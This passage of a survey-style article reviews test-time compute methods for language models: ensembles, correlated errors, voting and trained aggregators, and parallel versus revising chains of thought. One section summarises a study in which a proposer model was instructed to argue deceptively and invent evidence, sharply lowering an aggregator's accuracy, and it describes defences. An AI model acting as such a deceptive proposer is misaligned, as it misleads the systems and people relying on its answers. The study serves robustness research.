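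Discarding the two outliers raised accuracy by 1.1 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K, but lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.8 points. Discarding the two most typical answers instead hardly changed the mathematics scores and lowered the scores on the other five benchmarks. An unusual answer to a mathematics problem is more often wrong, whereas an unusual answer to an open-ended request may contain something useful. The effects are small, though, and filtering can discard correct answers. On a question about monthly payments for five phones, two models made different arithmetic errors in nearly identical wording. The filter kept both answers and discarded two correct solutions written in other styles, and the aggregator then gave a wrong answer.

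In another experiment, Abdulaal and colleagues repeatedly replaced the least helpful model with a copy of the most helpful one. When they optimised for GSM8K, the mixture became repeated samples of a single model (Self-MoA). Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 93.5% to 96.2%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 59.6% to 55.9%. Optimising for AlpacaEval instead raised the win rate to 61.7% and lowered GSM8K accuracy to 91.4%. They tuned and tested on the same benchmarks, so the gains are probably overstated, but the conflict between the two tasks is clear.

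Abdulaal and colleagues' Dynamic MoA therefore chooses the proposers separately for each question. GPT-4o lists the skills the question requires, then uses a table of the models' benchmark scores to select six proposers, with repeats allowed. This gives Dynamic MoA some of the task knowledge that TaskBest assumes. Dynamic MoA scored 86.05% on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 83.81% for the fixed mixture and 84.55% for Llama-3-70B alone. The comparison lacks a score for Qwen2-72B alone, an important baseline because both ensembles used this newer model as the final aggregator and Dynamic MoA could also choose it as a proposer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the aggregator, Dynamic MoA scored 93.12%, compared with 93.11% for Sonnet alone.

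### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Whether a second model adds anything depends on its errors, and these turn out to be much less independent than the different company names suggest. For numerical estimates there is a simple formula. If n estimates have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

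n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between answers' errors, on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unknown quantities. It was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. At those correlations, thirty answers from one model are worth 1.10 independent estimates. Taking the thirty answers from different models raises that only to 1.65.

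Choosing a model from another company reduces the overlap in errors only a little. For questions with right and wrong answers, researchers usually measure this overlap by correlating which questions each model got wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, did this for 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation on a mixed set of benchmarks was 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 across families. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. It estimated that all 17 together were worth fewer than three independent voters.

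Part of this correlation arises because some questions are hard for every model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and also between more accurate models. On Helm, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. This limits the benefit of mixing, because the models most worth combining also tend to make the same mistakes.

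Later measurements on particular tasks also found that different models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

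Neither model family nor a general diversity score reliably predicts which models will make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used a Vendi score based on estimated similarities between models to pick the 200 most diverse ensembles. Their members gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than those of equally capable ensembles, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

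Even the correlations between pairs of models don't show how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two are wrong together on a quarter of them, all three might fail together on a quarter of the questions, or never. Chen therefore counted joint failures in a larger pool of 67 models. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote or router could have answered those correctly. On the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond, there was no question that every model got wrong. But when Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Multiple-choice tests can make a mixed pool look more capable than it is, because with enough models, one of them will often guess correctly.

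### The condition under which mixing pays

A formula from Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, combines quality and diversity in one condition. Let μ be the average quality of the best single model's answers, M the average quality of a mixed set of proposals, and O the average quality of the best proposal in each set. Let s describe how well the aggregator chooses, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for always finding the best. The mixture beats the single model when

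s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

If μ is 70, M is 60 and O is 80, the aggregator has to recover more than half of the gap between a random proposal (M) and the best one (O) for the mixture to exceed μ. If the models are equally good, M equals μ, and any aggregator that does better than chance is enough. If the models all fail on the same questions, O is hardly above M, so a mixture with even one weak member may fall short of μ however well the aggregator chooses.

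The formula overstates the advantage of mixing by assuming that repeated samples of one model are all about equally good, so that an aggregator gains nothing by choosing among them. That may be roughly true of essays, but on mathematics problems a model's coverage rises steeply with more samples. In the supporting experiment, which used 42 tasks, answers that a judge chose from different models' outputs won 81% of comparisons with a single model, while answers chosen from three samples of one model won 51%. This evidence is weaker than the win rates suggest, because the effects shrank by 53% to 67% when judges that had played no part in the selection scored the answers. Merging the different models' answers into a new text won only 18% of comparisons, so the benefit of mixing depended heavily on the method of combining answers.

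Chen's experiments test the condition on questions whose answers a program can check. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on the hard benchmark and 2 points below it on the easy one. This happened because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Chen then compared groups of three different models, drawn from six with roughly similar accuracy (74% to 86.5%), with three samples from the best model. Errors correlated at 0.42 between the models and at 0.80 between the samples. The mixed groups scored 2.7 points higher on average, and they scored higher in all 60 random divisions of the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors correlated at 0.59, the lead fell to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

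Some tasks seem to favour mixing more strongly. On a formal-logic benchmark, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that a mixture of models beat the best single model with the same number of calls, even when the single model received varied prompts. But for most users, sampling the best model repeatedly is the safer default. Mixing helps when the models are of similar quality on the task and make different mistakes, and a user can check both conditions on a few hundred questions with known answers. To judge whether mixing would help, the user can compare how many of the best model's errors the second model gets right with how many another sample from the best model gets right.

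## What can an aggregator recover that a vote cannot?

An ensemble has to turn its proposals into one answer, whether they come from one model or several. A majority vote does this without another model call, so an aggregator call is worth paying for only if it gets enough questions right that the vote gets wrong. The number of such questions depends on how often the proposers are right and how their mistakes are distributed.

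### The gap between a vote and coverage

Suppose five independent samples are each correct with probability 0.4, and all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer. The vote is right only if at least three samples are correct, which has probability

10 · 0.4³ · 0.6² + 5 · 0.4⁴ · 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

Coverage, the probability that at least one of the five samples is correct, is much higher at 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922. The gap of 60.5 percentage points between coverage and the vote's accuracy comes from sets with exactly one correct sample (25.9%) or exactly two (34.6%). In these sets, the aggregator has the right answer in its prompt, but more samples support the wrong answer.

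The gap varies greatly with the assumptions:

| Chance that a sample is correct | Wrong answers | Majority vote | Coverage | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | all the same | 31.7% | 92.2% | 60.5 |
| 60% | all the same | 68.3% | 99.0% | 30.7 |
| 40% | all different | 71.5% | 92.2% | 20.7 |
| 80% on half the questions, 0% on the rest | all the same | 47.1% | 50.0% | 2.9 |

When the wrong answers are all different, two correct samples are enough to win the vote, and a single correct sample wins a five-way tie one time in five. In the last row, samples are still correct 40% of the time on average, but their errors are correlated because on half the questions every sample is wrong. The vote then recovers nearly every correct answer that appears among the samples, so an aggregator that picks among them can add very little.

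Real samples are correlated too, though less than in the last row. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, drew sets of eight solutions from the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B on the 2025 AIME. A single solution was correct 35.7% of the time, a vote over eight was correct 45.9% of the time, and coverage was 61.4%. If the samples had been independent and the questions equally hard, coverage would have been 97%.

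An aggregator can also lose questions that the vote would have won. Let V be the accuracy of the vote and G the gap between the vote and coverage. Suppose the aggregator rescues a fraction r of the correct minorities, spoils a fraction s of the correct majorities, and finds the right answer in a fraction w of the sets where every sample is wrong. It beats the vote when

r·G + w·(1 − V − G) > s·V

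If w is zero, the aggregator needs a rescue rate about half its spoil rate in the first row of the table and 16 times its spoil rate in the last row.

### Vote, scorer, selector and synthesiser

| Method | Extra model calls for N drafts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | none | short answers that a program can match |
| Scorer | none with tests; M·N if a model rates each draft M times | tests, or a model that rates single drafts reliably |
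| Selector | usually one | a model that compares drafts reliably |
| Synthesiser | one | a model that can check drafts and write a better answer |

A vote that compares raw text counts "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) rules out voting for code because checking whether two programs are equivalent is too hard. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) adapts the vote to longer text by converting each draft into a vector that represents its meaning, clustering the vectors, and returning a representative draft from the largest cluster. But on open-ended text, this method did no better than a single sample, because the drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

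A good set of tests can score code drafts reliably and with little compute. Without tests, the model can judge its own solutions. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) ranks solutions to competitive programming problems by how many times the model judges them correct. These judgments also guide revisions, so a wrong one can lead the model to revise a correct solution. For this reason, the system breaks ties in favor of the solution with fewer revisions.

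Scoring drafts with a model can take a lot of compute. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) counts M·N calls to rate N drafts M times each, which may take more compute than writing the drafts. Scoring can also be less accurate than a vote. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a 72-billion-parameter scorer picked the right answer on 40.4% of the AIME questions, compared with 45.9% for the vote. But when the drafts came from Qwen3-1.7B with its chain of thought switched off, the scorer was right 18.6% of the time and the vote 15.4%. Only 10% of those drafts were correct, so the right answer was often too rare to win a vote.

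A selector reads all the drafts together, so it can compare them directly before picking one. It can also run after a vote. If a problem requires sound reasoning as well as the right answer, *Extending Test-Time Scaling* has a model pick the best solution among those that reached the most common answer.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, a selector that concentrates on the points where the drafts disagree. It splits each draft into steps, merges steps with nearly the same meaning into a tree, and uses a model to pick the better-supported branch wherever the tree divides. On the keystroke question, the model would compare only the two counts of three-digit numbers, not the steps that all the drafts share.

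A synthesiser can work with essays and code as well as numbers. In the original MoA experiments, merging did better than picking one proposal. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) also found that synthesis significantly outperformed every selection method it tested on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Maryanskyy and colleagues found the opposite when they merged different models' answers, so synthesis is not always better for open-ended text.

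### Can a right answer come from wrong drafts?

Of the four methods, only a synthesiser can exceed coverage. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, showed that even a small model can do this under favourable conditions. In an artificial task, the answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong draft. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 76.7% of these questions right when it read the drafts, and none when it saw only the problem or only the drafts' final answers.

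On real problems, an aggregator seems to rarely find the right answer when every draft is wrong. *Compute as Teacher* found that synthesis gave a different answer from the vote on 5% to 7% of questions, and was right on about 1% of questions when every draft was wrong. Even in those cases, the model may have solved the problem afresh during the aggregator call instead of combining parts of the drafts.

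Farmanfarmaian tested this by having the same model solve each problem again without seeing any drafts. The test used 60 competition problems and 472 sets of four drafts, sorted by how many of the four were correct.

| Correct drafts out of four | Aggregator | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

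When every draft was wrong, the aggregator still found the right answer 15.5% of the time, but it would have done better without the drafts. Its wrong answers matched one of the drafts' answers in 85% to 89% of cases, compared with 37% to 51% for fresh attempts made without the drafts. It also wrote about 1,700 tokens, while a fresh attempt used about 8,300. Drafts copied from unrelated problems lowered accuracy too, so errors in the drafts cannot fully explain the loss. Perhaps the model reasons less when its prompt already contains finished solutions. The evidence comes from only one small model, and when every draft was wrong, the aggregator and the fresh attempt had different results on only about 20 problems.

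An example from Zhao and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They say their aggregator combined useful strategies from eight wrong drafts to find the area of a region in space. In the excerpt they print of its reasoning, the model reaches 510, notes that the drafts gave answers such as 15, 28 and 508, and eventually keeps 510. It may have combined the drafts' strategies, or it may mostly have solved the problem itself.

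In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), the aggregators' accuracy never exceeded the coverage of the first four drafts. The paper concludes from this that models cannot build correct solutions from incorrect ones. That is too strong, because an aggregator can solve some questions that every draft got wrong and still score below coverage if it fails on enough questions that a draft got right. The result does suggest that coverage is a sensible practical limit to plan around.

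### Training a model to aggregate

Most of the gain must therefore come from recognising correct drafts in the minority, and a model can learn to do this. Zhao and colleagues trained an aggregator, AggLM, starting from Qwen3-1.7B. They sampled 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems and divided them into sets of eight. They told the model in the prompt that any, all or none of the solutions might be correct, and used reinforcement learning to reward it when its final answer was right.

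The aggregator's accuracy depended on which examples it was trained on. In most sets, the most common answer was already right, so a model trained on all of them could usually succeed by choosing that answer. Zhao and colleagues kept every hard set, in which the most common answer was wrong, and added half as many easy ones. The aggregator trained on this mixture scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 46.1% when trained on only hard sets and 46.7% when trained on all sets.

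They tested AggLM on drafts from Qwen3-1.7B and from the stronger Qwen3-8B. HMMT is another school mathematics competition, and each competition has 30 problems.

| Method, with eight drafts | AIME 2025, 1.7B drafts | HMMT 2025, 1.7B drafts | AIME 2025, 8B drafts | HMMT 2025, 8B drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 35.7% | 22.8% | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| Majority vote | 45.9% | 26.7% | 78.7% | 56.4% |
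| Untrained 1.7B aggregator | 44.9% | 27.9% | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| AggLM (1.7B) | 50.0% | 32.1% | 79.7% | 60.7% |
| Coverage | 61.4% | 44.3% | 83.5% | 65.5% |

With the 1.7B model's drafts, AggLM closed just over a quarter of the gap between the vote and coverage on AIME, and just under a third on HMMT. It also used fairly few tokens, about 3,200 per AIME question compared with about 10,600 for each draft. On three of the four competitions tested, AggLM with eight drafts beat a vote over sixteen. Training the proposer on the same problems raised its AIME accuracy only to 37.2%, so most of the improvement came from learning to aggregate.

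Models smaller than the one that wrote the drafts can also learn to aggregate them. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to read five drafts from a 7-billion-parameter model. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the vote scored 49.7%, while the smallest aggregator scored 54.7% and the largest 56.1%, close to the coverage of 59.7%. The advantage was smaller with drafts from a Llama model, where the 3-billion-parameter aggregator scored 42.0%, above the vote's 39.5% but below the 43.4% of a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on far more data. On general-knowledge questions, the gains over the vote were minor.

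In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate a stronger reasoning model, both at solving problems directly and at improving on four drafts. The resulting model, GSR-7B, averaged 73.6% over five benchmarks when it aggregated four of its own drafts, while a vote over the same drafts scored 70.5%. Aggregation takes a fifth call, but a vote over five drafts would have scored 71.1%, still 2.5 points lower.

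Systems from 2026 also train the proposer to write drafts that an aggregator can use. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same approach, which leaves the aggregator with near-duplicates. ParaGator, from Aggarwal and colleagues, rewards the proposer when at least one of several attempts is correct, and rewards the aggregator only for a correct final answer. After one aggregation, it averaged 30.3% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 25.5% for the same base model trained in the style of AggLM. The advantage came from better drafts, as ParaGator's single drafts scored 26.2% and the AggLM-style model's scored 19.7%. Aggregation itself added less to ParaGator's score (4.1 points) than to the AggLM-style model's (5.8 points).

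*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) rewards a draft according to how often the aggregator succeeds with sets that include it. A wrong draft can therefore earn credit if it contains a useful idea. Under a majority vote, a model trained this way did about as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but when the models aggregated repeatedly, it scored up to 13.5% higher. The training apparently made the drafts more useful to an aggregator without making their most common answer more accurate.

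### How often do aggregators rescue and spoil answers?

Trained aggregators usually produce the correct answer even when only a minority of the drafts have it. When exactly one of four drafts was correct, GSR-7B answered correctly 60.2% of the time. A vote did so 18.8% of the time, because it can succeed in this case only when the wrong answers differ from one another. GSR-7B was also right 5.9% of the time when no draft was correct, and nearly always right when three or four were.

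Yang and colleagues measured both rates for AgentAuditor, using models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It rescued 65.4% of correct minorities on GSM8K and 81.8% on problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition. It spoiled 2.7% of correct majorities on GSM8K and 8.3% on the AMC. With the GSM8K rates and a vote accuracy of 83.5%, it would match the vote's accuracy if only about 3.5% of the questions had a correct minority. Its average improvement over the vote was only about 3.2 points across four benchmarks, which suggests that correct minorities were uncommon. Some of the rescues may not come from comparing drafts, because AgentAuditor may also solve the problem afresh when choosing between the remaining answers.

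Untrained aggregators can also have high rescue rates, but they seem to spoil more. In Farmanfarmaian's test, the aggregator scored 51.6 points above the vote when one draft was correct and 7.3 points below it when two or more were, although the second difference could be due to chance. At those rates, the aggregator is more accurate overall if sets with one correct draft are more than about one-seventh as common as sets with two or more.

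Zhao and colleagues found that AggLM improved on the vote most when the most common answer had little support, and did about as well as the vote when it had a lot. Users can measure this support without knowing the correct answer, so it would be reasonable to accept the vote when most drafts agree and run an aggregator only when they are split. This would save calls, but users would also accept any mistake that most of the drafts share.

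### When aggregation fails

The drafts may not all fit in an aggregator's prompt. Eight chains of thought from Qwen3-1.7B come to roughly 85,000 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues allowed prompts of at most 16,384, so they gave AggLM only the solutions that the model wrote after its chain of thought. Qi and colleagues left out training sets whose drafts exceeded 4,000 tokens in total. The aggregation method in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) keeps only the last part of each chain. Shortening a draft can remove the step where it went wrong. Adding drafts does not always help, even when they fit. As Zhao and colleagues increased the number of drafts, the untrained aggregator improved much more slowly than AggLM and often stayed below the vote.

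An aggregator weaker than its proposers can score lower than a single draft. Qi and colleagues gave the five drafts to an untrained 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 61.2% on GSM8K, compared with 89.0% for a single draft. But size and problem-solving ability do not fully determine how well a model aggregates. AggLM improved on the vote even with drafts from a model almost five times its size. In *Learning to Refine*, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 54.4% of the 2024 AIME problems by itself did slightly worse as an aggregator than a vote over its own drafts. A 32-billion-parameter instruction-following model that solved only 18.6% beat the vote by 3.1 points.

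That paper found clear gains from untrained aggregators only when they had about 14 billion parameters or more. Newer models may need fewer, since Aggarwal and colleagues report gains over the vote with two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and with the much larger Kimi-K2-Thinking.

Shared errors cause two problems. If every draft is wrong, the aggregator has no correct answer to select. If most drafts make the same mistake, as often happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the right answer may be present, but the aggregator has to choose it over a more common wrong one. Yang and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge may favour the majority even when its reasoning is weaker. They trained AgentAuditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches with varying levels of support, so that it could not learn to rely on popularity.

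One misleading proposer can also do more damage to an aggregator than to a vote. In a vote among seven, a bad member has only one vote, but an aggregator reads its arguments and may adopt its conclusion. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied this in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, using an MoA with two layers of three models and a final aggregator. When they told one model to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, which erased the benefit of using an ensemble.

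The effect was larger on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The final aggregator could not see the passage and had to rely on the other models' arguments. It answered 92.8% of the questions correctly when those models were honest, but only 44.3% when one model in the second layer was deceptive. This is close to a worst case, because Wolf and colleagues split the passage among the models and the aggregator could not check the models' claims. The honest models had also received the correct answers, so the 92.8% does not measure what an ordinary ensemble could achieve.

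Larger aggregators resisted deception better, although a Llama model with 405 billion parameters did only slightly better than one with 70 billion. Deceptive models in the second layer did less harm when they took the honest first-layer answers into account. Wolf and colleagues propose defences that don't require labelling the deceptive model in advance, and report that these recover most of the lost performance. The defences draw on the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated votes with random draws to stop any one family from controlling the result. An ensemble can similarly limit how much its final answer depends on any single proposer.

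## With equal tokens, do several attempts beat one longer chain of thought?

With a limit of 16,000 tokens for one question, a user could run several separate chains of thought and take a vote, or run one much longer chain. Two studies from 2025 reached opposite results about which is better. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (June 2025) found in *Does Thinking More always Help?* that a vote over parallel chains beat one extended chain by about 22 points. Sharma and Chopra (November 2025) found in *The Sequential Edge* that a run that kept revising its own work beat parallel chains in 43 of 45 set-ups. Both studies matched the total number of tokens the models could write, but they differed in how they lengthened the single run and how many tokens they allowed each parallel chain, which probably explains most of the disagreement. The rest depends on the task, especially on how many consecutive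 steps must be correct.

### Forcing a chain past its natural end

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a special marker and then gives its answer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a method for controlling the chain's length. The software lengthens the chain by suppressing the marker and adding the word "Wait", or shortens it by inserting the marker early.

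Ghosal and colleagues applied budget forcing to three reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They tested the models on GSM8K, on 500 problems from MATH (MATH-500) and on the 2024 AIME. For the parallel version, they ran independent chains that together used the same number of tokens, and took a majority vote. The smallest model produced these results on GSM8K:

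| Use of the tokens | Thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, natural length | 385 | 82.2% |
| One chain, extended to its best length | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| One chain, extended much further | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| Parallel chains and a vote | 16,000 | about 92.3% |

Since 16,000 tokens is enough for about 41 chains of natural length, the comparison was between a vote among roughly 41 ordinary attempts and one attempt stretched to 41 times its usual length. The vote led the stretched chain by 22 points, but it led a single chain of the best length by only 5, and that chain used about one-fifteenth of the tokens. However, a user would have to find the best length beforehand, and it varies between tasks. On MATH-500, where the model normally wrote 2,657 tokens, accuracy was 1.5 points higher at 4,983 tokens but 5 points lower at 16,109. Forcing every chain to exactly the same length,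 whatever the question needed, did even worse, and the vote's lead at 16,000 tokens grew to about 47 points.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the extra thinking makes the answers more random and does not improve the reasoning. In their simplified model, answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_π and variance σ_π², and the reward is a bell curve with its centre at μ_r and variance σ_r². The expected reward is then

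E[r] = 1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²)) · exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²)))

If the answers centre on the wrong value, spreading them out at first makes more of them land near the right one, but past a certain point most land far from it. That point is where σ_r² + σ_π² = (μ_r − μ_π)². One test of this idea was to sample several final answers after each "Wait" and measure their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the chain grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

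The measurement helps to explain the late decline, since a model this erratic will often abandon a right answer. It doesn't show that the early gain was an illusion, though the paper concludes that it was. The simplified model keeps μ_π fixed, so it assumes that thinking can't move the answers towards the right one. The rise from 82.2% to 87.3% could equally come from the language model correcting its mistakes.

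### Long chains that nobody forced

Accuracy also falls with length when the model ends the chain itself. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted R1's chains into five groups by length. On several AIME 2024 problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared chains for the same question. The shortest chain was 25% to 50% shorter than a random one and, on mathematics benchmarks, 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate on average. The longest chain used up to 75% more tokens than a random one and was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate.

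Differences in question difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the chains all answer the same question. But a chain may be long because the model made an early mistake, ran into contradictions and kept writing. If so, cutting it off early would leave the solution unfinished and probably wouldn't improve the answer. The finding is more useful to someone who already runs several chains, since it suggests trusting the ones that finish first.

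Across models, however, longer chains go with higher accuracy. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* found that accuracy on programming problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the average chain length over successive stages of reinforcement learning. Training can teach a model to use a long chain well, but adding "Wait" to a finished chain evidently does not.

### Revising the work in steps

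Sharma and Chopra lengthened the single run by giving the model new instructions after a first attempt of at most 4,096 tokens. In the next call, they gave the model that attempt and asked it to review its reasoning, look for gaps or errors, and verify its approach. They compared three, six and nine such steps with the same number of parallel chains, each also limited to 4,096 tokens. The five open models were two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, two Qwen3 instruction-following models and Kimi-K2. The table gives the accuracy of both methods for some of the models and benchmarks.

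| Model and benchmark | Revision, 3 steps | Revision, 6 steps | Revision, 9 steps | Parallel, 3 chains | Parallel, 6 chains | Parallel, 9 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA-Diamond | 65.2% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 57.6% | 63.6% | 64.1% |
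| Kimi-K2, GPQA-Diamond | 74.2% | 74.8% | 74.3% | 71.7% | 73.7% | 73.2% |

Revision's 46.7-point lead with Qwen3-235B is the largest in the study, and the token limit probably caused much of it. A parallel chain that reaches 4,096 tokens without an answer adds nothing to the vote, but a revising run can continue from the same place in its next step, so six steps give it up to 24,576 tokens for one solution. AIME solutions can need more than 4,096 tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a small reasoning model wrote about 10,600 per solution. Qwen3-235B's parallel scores on AIME 2024 fit this explanation. They were 43.3% with three chains and 40.0% with six or nine, as one would expect if the same few problems were short enough to finish each time. On GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions may need less working, revision's lead with GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2 was at most about 4 points.

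In a separate test, Sharma and Chopra gave Qwen3-30B budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond. Revision led at every budget, by 6.6 to 8.9 points. In the main experiment, revision's lead with the same model was 7.6 points at 12,288 tokens but only 2.1 points at 24,576 or 36,864. Revision had nearly stopped improving at those larger budgets, and the parallel chains were catching up.

The revising run also benefited from a vote, because Sharma and Chopra combined the answers from all its steps. Their preferred rule gives each answer a weight of 1/H, where H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, so confident steps count for more. Using this rule on parallel chains raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.4 points over an ordinary majority vote, too little to explain the large gaps. Later steps did tend to be better. A rule that gave steadily more weight to later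 steps was best or tied for best in 90% of 30 set-ups, compared with 17% for one that strongly favoured early steps. The exact figures need some caution because the AIME has only 30 problems and two of the paper's tables conflict. For GPT-OSS-120B with six steps on AIME 2024, one table gives 66.7% and the other gives at most 56.7%.

The revision instruction in this study also begins with "Wait", so that word can't explain the opposite results. Ghosal and colleagues added it to chains that reasoning models had already finished. Sharma and Chopra added it to attempts that the limit had often cut short, and three of their five models were instruction-following models that don't normally write a long chain of thought before answering. Extra tokens could still improve the answers in those conditions.

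Extra steps can also help when the model checks its previous attempt. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 456 hard programming problems. In the sequential version, the model judged its program eight times and, if any verdict was negative, rewrote the program with one of the negative verdicts in the prompt. The parallel version used the verdicts only to rank independent programs. A single program took about 60,000 tokens and was right 34% of the time. At 160,000 tokens, revision reached about 49% and the parallel version about 45%. Revision rose to about 55% at 500,000 tokens and then levelled off.

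This comparison is fairer to the parallel side, because every program could reach its natural end and both versions used the same trained judge. Revision still gained more per token, presumably because the judge's verdict helps to rewrite a program as well as score it. The judge also limited the parallel version. In a test with eight programs, an earlier version of the model picked a correct one for 48% of problems, although at least one was correct for 54%. Combining many threads with many rounds did better than either method, but used a far larger budget.

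### Choosing the answer can reverse the result

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that the last step of a parallel method can strongly affect its score. They tested five low-cost reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, with output limits of up to four times that of a single attempt. In the parallel method, a model wrote three answers and then judged them in a fourth call. On 100 programming tasks, this method scored an average of 8.6 points lower than a single attempt.

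Most of the loss occurred because the judging call often returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues applied other selection rules to the same saved programs, the loss became a gain. The parallel version scored 3.6 points above a single attempt when they kept the first available program whenever the judge failed. It scored 6.8 points above when they dropped the judge and picked the program that passed the most public example tests.

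On 60 mathematics problems, three answers and a judge scored 4.0 points higher on average than one attempt. Revision gained 0.8 points on mathematics and lost 0.5 on programming, though only two of the models had enough context for it. The two methods had the same limit but used different numbers of tokens, so these results, which seem to favour parallel attempts, are not a comparison at equal tokens. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on mathematics, three answers and a judge cost about 3.5 times as much as one answer, and revision cost 1.9 times as much. A revision run ended if the critique approved the first answer, which probably happened often.

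Yang and colleagues also give a simple formula for when revision helps. If p is the accuracy of the first answers, r the fraction of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the fraction of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − p)·r − p·d

Revision therefore helps when p < r/(r + d). If the first answers are right 80% of the time, the repair rate has to be more than four times the spoil rate. If they are right 30% of the time, a repair rate a little under half the spoil rate is enough. When a token limit cuts attempts short, p is low and the attempts are easy to improve, which favours revision in a study like Sharma and Chopra's. There is much less to repair in a strong model's finished answers.

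Leaving the judge's calls out of the budget can also bias a comparison. Yang and colleagues list six earlier studies that compared parallel with sequential methods, and three of them omitted those calls.

### Many correct steps in a row

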